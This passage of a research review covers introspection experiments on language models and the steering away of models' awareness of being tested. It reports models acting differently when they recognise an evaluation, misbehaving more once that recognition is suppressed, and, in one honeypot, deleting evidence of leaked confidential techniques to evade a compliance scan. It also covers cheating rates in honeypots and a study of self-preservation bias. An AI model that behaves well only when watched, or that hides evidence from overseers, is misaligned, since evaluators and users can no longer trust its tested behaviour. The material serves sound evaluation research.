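The circuit in Gemma suggests how a model could detect an injected concept without identifying it. Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the researchers inject "granite", but all the carriers feed into the same few gates. The gates can signal that something is unusual without signaling what it is. "Content-agnostic" describes what the model can report, but its sensitivity still varies by concept. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments".

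Lederman and Mahowald also found a bias that Lindsey's unrelated questions would have missed. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer and strength where the two questions gave different results, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it did either of these, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect. But this result holds at only some layers and strengths, and a control question must closely resemble the main one to reveal the bias.

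In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect interventions at all. They added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, they could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is odd.

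Zou and colleagues reply that detecting something unusual inside the network can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state *as* a state. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length, and be right every time without any such representation.

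### Models trained to detect steering

Training can make detection far more reliable. For *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest detected 43.3% after training. None of the seven reported an injection in runs without one.

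Their theoretical argument explains why such training can succeed. Suppose activations on ordinary prompts vary with covariance matrix Σ. The best possible detector of a push of strength α along v then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

If v has length 1 and lies along an independent axis on which ordinary activations have standard deviation σ, the ratio is α/σ. A push of α = 4 gives a ratio of 2 where σ is 2, but 8 where σ is 0.5. Strong pushes are easiest to detect in directions where activations ordinarily vary little, and extreme clamps are often pushes of this kind.

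The trained detectors were less general than this ideal detector. The researchers tested one model on vectors built by other methods and scaled to equal length. The model detected 64–96% of these vectors when their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% when it was below 0.3.

Many steering experiments assume that the model can't tell it is being steered. If it can, its behaviour might change because it detected the steering rather than because of what the vector represents. For example, a model steered towards trust might become more cautious because it detected an intervention. An experimenter could test for this by steering with an unrelated concept that the model detects equally often. If detection causes the change, the unrelated concept should make the model more cautious too.

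This concern does not undermine most existing results. Before training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections, and detecting an injection did not help them resist it. The researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also cut Gemma's score on a school mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%.

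### Deception features and claims of experience

Concept injection works because the experimenter knows which concept was injected and can check the model's report against it. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied whether a model is conscious, which nobody knows.

Researchers first prompted models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back into the process. When asked afterwards about any direct experience, seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models claimed to have some in 66–100% of trials. Six of them almost never did so after a prompt about Roman history, after a prompt about consciousness in general, or with no earlier prompt. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed experience in every trial with no earlier prompt.

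To test whether such claims were role-play, the researchers steered SAE features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features together, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They ran 50 trials with suppression and 50 with amplification. They also steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and while it responded to prompts for content that models are trained to avoid.

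| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims after any of the three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, from 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model's claims of experience were an act, amplifying the deception and role-play features should have produced more of them. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experience. They take the TruthfulQA result as a sign that the features affect honesty in general. They don't claim that the model is conscious.

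This reading depends heavily on the features' labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the ten features that occurred most often in a set of deceptive answers, including "negation", "data privacy" and "darkness and secrecy". Such features can be common in deceptive answers because lying often involves denying or withholding something. Amplifying a feature for negation could turn "Yes, I am" into "No, I am not" without making the model less honest. However, that study did not examine the features that Berg and colleagues steered. Negation alone also does not explain the TruthfulQA result well, because many correct answers there deny a popular belief.

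The features might instead control how guarded or scripted the model's answers are. With the features suppressed, typical answers were short and immediate, such as "Yes. I am here. Now." With them amplified, the model recited that it was a program designed to process information. The TruthfulQA comparison doesn't settle which account is right because it compares suppression with amplification, not with an unmodified model. Amplification may have made the answers worse without suppression making them any more honest. Toxicity and political bias scores also rose under amplification. Berg and colleagues describe these changes as unsystematic, but the changes are a further hint that the features affect more than honesty.

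The control prompts rule out a bias towards answering "yes" in every context, but not one that depends on the self-focus prompt, like the biases Lederman and Mahowald found. The researchers could have tested for this by keeping the self-focus prompt and asking the model whether it had hands.

Even if the features control honesty, an honest answer can be wrong. A model that learned to describe itself from human writing might represent "I am conscious" as true because human authors are conscious. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human self-description without representing the imitation as role-play. In that case, suppressing role-play features wouldn't stop the imitation, and the rise in claims of consciousness would be little evidence of whether they are accurate.

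### From planted states to ordinary ones

Lindsey notes that concept injection puts a model in a situation that never occurs in training or normal use. This limits what the results show about ordinary states if the model detects an injected concept, such as bread, because it doesn't fit a conversation about an experiment. The model's usual states arise from the conversation and fit it, so the same mechanism wouldn't respond to them. A model could therefore be good at detecting injections and still describe its ordinary reasoning inaccurately.

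In another experiment, closer to normal use, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in an unrelated answer himself, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. If he injected the bread vector while the model processed the earlier sentence, it became more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect, so the model's reply about its intention must have depended partly on the earlier activations.

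In this experiment, the prompt doesn't mention injections, and checking what it meant to say could help a model in ordinary conversations, where users sometimes attribute statements to it that it didn't make. Injection also worked best at an earlier layer than in the detection experiment, which suggests a different mechanism. Success at one kind of self-report therefore gives little reason to trust another. The model's answer depended on its internal state, but its explanation was false.

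A model may also be in a state that it does not report. Ferrara (*All Quiet on the Neural Front*, 2026) injected the pain direction into three open models. They named pain no more often than their own altered text would explain, although the injection changed their choices and a simple classifier could detect it from their activations. A more direct test of ordinary reports would start with a state that a model reaches by itself, change it within its natural range, and check whether the report changes to match.

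## Suppressing awareness of being tested

Developers test models before release by giving them chances to misbehave, but a model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is *verbalised* if the model writes that it may be in a test, and *unverbalised* if only its activations show it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

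When a model can detect that it is being tested, researchers can make the tests more realistic. They can also suppress the features that seem to represent this detection, then run the same test again. If the model then misbehaves more, its good behaviour may have depended on detecting the test.

### The counterfactual

Evaluators want to know what the model would do with the same prompt if it took the situation as real. What they observe is its behaviour after they subtract a multiple of some vector v from its activations. The result combines two things:

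observed change = change through awareness + change by other routes

Only the first term answers the evaluators' question. To estimate it from the experiment, they have to assume that v represents the recognition of a test and not something that accompanies it, that the subtraction brings this recognition to the level it has in real use, and that the second term is zero.

An easily overlooked assumption is that suppression sets the feature to its level in real use. Suppose a feature averages 4 on test prompts and 1 in ordinary conversations. Clamping it to 1 would match its average in real use. Subtracting 10 from 4 gives −6, a value no natural input produces, and the model might then be more gullible than it ever is with real users.

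Even if all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to the prompts tested. If those prompts are contrived, the model may respond to them differently than it would to real situations, even when it is unaware of being tested.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model in 2025, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took their vectors from three sources.

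- Four SAE features had become more active on tests of misalignment over the course of training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six more came from less systematic searches, such as looking at which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested. One had the label "living in a simulation or dream".
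- Four were differences between the activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

They then steered against one vector at a time, at every token position. They chose the strengths by hand to make the effects as large as possible without badly degrading the text, and excluded garbled answers.

The main evaluation used 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model an apparent opportunity to do wrong. Suppressing any of the vectors significantly reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions.

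| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, vectors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is due, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the model originally refused partly because it was aware of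 being tested, even though it didn't say so, but notes that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features. This reduced mentions of a test less than the main interventions did and led to no misaligned actions. Random SAE features are a better control than arbitrary directions because the SAE learned them from the model's own activations. But the researchers matched the lengths of the random features only to those of the other SAE features. The four vectors made from pairs of prompts had different lengths, so the control doesn't properly cover them, including the one whose suppression led the model to delete files.

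The highest rate, 8–9%, also comes from the most effective vector at a strength chosen to produce large effects. Most of the other vectors gave rates of zero or 1–5%, where 1% is one prompt out of 100. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without steering, so even the most effective suppression did not make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often than Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and suppressing some of the vectors made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4.

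The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. Several vectors increased the behaviour that the auditor flagged, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

The researchers also examined 1,000 honeypot answers from unsteered runs of the earlier snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This held even when the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt. The features may therefore play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they explain little of the variation in misbehaviour.

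### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other tests. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than the tests suggest, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

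When Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, using three vectors made from pairs of prompts, suppression had a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in previous models. Anthropic still called the effect modest overall. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, also called the effect modest, although that model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones.

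By September, Anthropic was also reading unverbalised awareness more directly, using a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns an activation into a written description (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026). In one long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the descriptions referred to scoring and evaluation, though neither the user nor the model had mentioned them. Such readings can suggest that a model recognises a test, but they don't measure how it would behave if it didn't. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model connected the internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether awareness made those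 choices better or worse, or by how much.

### Checking the method against a known answer

Nobody knows how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it took the honeypots as real, so the size of the change can't show whether suppression worked. Hua and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training a model to behave differently when tested, so they knew what behaviour to expect outside tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* summarises their finding that intervening on activations can weaken the test-specific behaviour and make outputs more like those in deployment.

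*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same idea to a model trained to output a marker that is highly sensitive to whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. Researchers can count the marker even when the model never mentions a test. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering vectors did not work as well as the prompts, even after the researchers selected the best steering method.

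If a vector only partly removes a model's recognition that it is being tested, the system cards' results will tend to understate the effect of that recognition. A method that works on a model trained to show a marker or a quirk of style could still mislead on a production model. The trained habit is simple, and removing it needn't disturb anything else. But a production model's caution may share features with its recognition of tests, so removing the recognition could also change the caution.

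Changing the prompt is a useful cross-check because it doesn't force activations to artificial values. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in one environment, and the line may have worked partly as a warning. The reverse is harder to test, because a suspicious model may not believe a line saying that the situation is real.

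### When misbehaviour rises

A rise in misbehavior may come from general disruption to the model. This is less likely if suppressing random features of equal length doesn't cause the same rise, and if the model's unrelated abilities remain intact. The model's answers can also provide evidence. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the data policy. It had evidently read and understood the rule, so confusion is a poor explanation for that case.

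It is harder to rule out that the vector also suppresses caution. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) objects to the whole approach because a steering vector that overlaps with the model's representation of refusal can change behaviour directly, whatever its effect on awareness. Suppose v and a refusal direction r both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.2. Subtracting 10 units of v then removes 2 units of r. If the model normally has 3 units of r when it refuses, 1 is left.

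Anthropic thinks this possibility is less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' labels refer to good or bad behaviour. This is weak reassurance, since a vector can affect more than its construction suggests. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, and found that it also reduced agreement with correct statements. It also cites evidence that vectors for apparently harmless behaviours can change how often jailbreaks succeed, and that their similarity to the refusal direction predicts the size of the change. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that, in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming did.

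An experimenter can remove the overlap before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

Subtracting v′ leaves the amount of r unchanged at that layer. If misbehaviour still rises, direct overlap with r can't be the reason. Clamping r to its original value in all later layers would be a stricter control, but it might hide the effect the evaluator is looking for. If recognising a test makes a model behave well by making it more cautious, that caution should be allowed to fall when awareness is suppressed.

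Another control is to suppress the same vector in conversations that the model already takes as real. If the vector affects only the recognition of tests, suppressing it there should change little. The "fake or suspicious content" feature is a good candidate for this check, because a less suspicious model might also trust a real fraudster. The check would also help decide between Anthropic's two readings of the Opus 4.6 result. thezvi remarks that the second reading should not be very difficult to test.

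Suppression might also work only by changing what the model writes. In the automated audits of Sonnet 4.5, runs with fewer mentions of a test tended to contain more concerning behaviour. Anthropic notes that recognising a test internally could cause both the mentions and the better behaviour, or that writing "this appears to be a test" could itself restrain the model. Experimenters can separate these explanations by inserting or removing such statements without steering. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) inserted text into Qwen3-32B's reasoning where it had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 insertions changed the model's compliance in the direction they had predicted, so the written statements have an effect of their own.

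### When nothing changes

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed test awareness to check whether models were hiding a self-preservation bias because they recognised the test. The measured bias did not increase in either of the two models reported. The simplest explanation is that neither model was hiding anything. The same could be true of Sonnet 4.5 on the financial-crimes test, where misbehaviour stayed at zero.

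But a steered model may still recognise a test without mentioning it. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced verbalised awareness without much affecting unverbalised awareness, at least by some measures. A drop in mentions of testing is therefore poor evidence that the model now treats the situation as real. Other features may carry the same information, and later layers may restore what the intervention removed, as they did after ablations in GPT-2. A model that detects the steering might even treat it as evidence of a test.

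Evaluators can check whether any awareness of being tested remains by examining later layers with a tool that doesn't rely on the suppressed vector, or by asking the steered model whether the situation is real. They also need a positive control, such as a model trained to behave differently in tests, to show that the same procedure can uncover hidden behaviour.

The effects of suppressing different kinds of test awareness can also cancel out. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often, depending on the steering, when it treated them as tests of its capabilities than when it treated them as tests of its limits. Suppose 30 of 100 answers mention a test of capabilities and another 30 mention a test of limits. Suppressing either kind of awareness would halve the total, but suppressing the first should lower compliance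 and suppressing the second should raise it. Suppressing both may hardly change the overall compliance rate.

Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.1 include cases where recognising a test seems to have made behaviour worse. In some, mostly from an early snapshot, the model appeared to regard the environment as fake and its refusal as the thing being tested, but complied anyway. Suppressing awareness might improve behaviour in those cases and worsen it in others, so the effects could cancel out in an average. Damage to the model from the intervention can also hide an effect, because carrying out a harmful plan takes some competence. If reduced awareness raises misbehaviour by 5 percentage points and the damage lowers it by 5, the measured rate stays the same. Reporting results for each scenario, along with scores on equally difficult harmless tasks, would make such cancellations easier to find.
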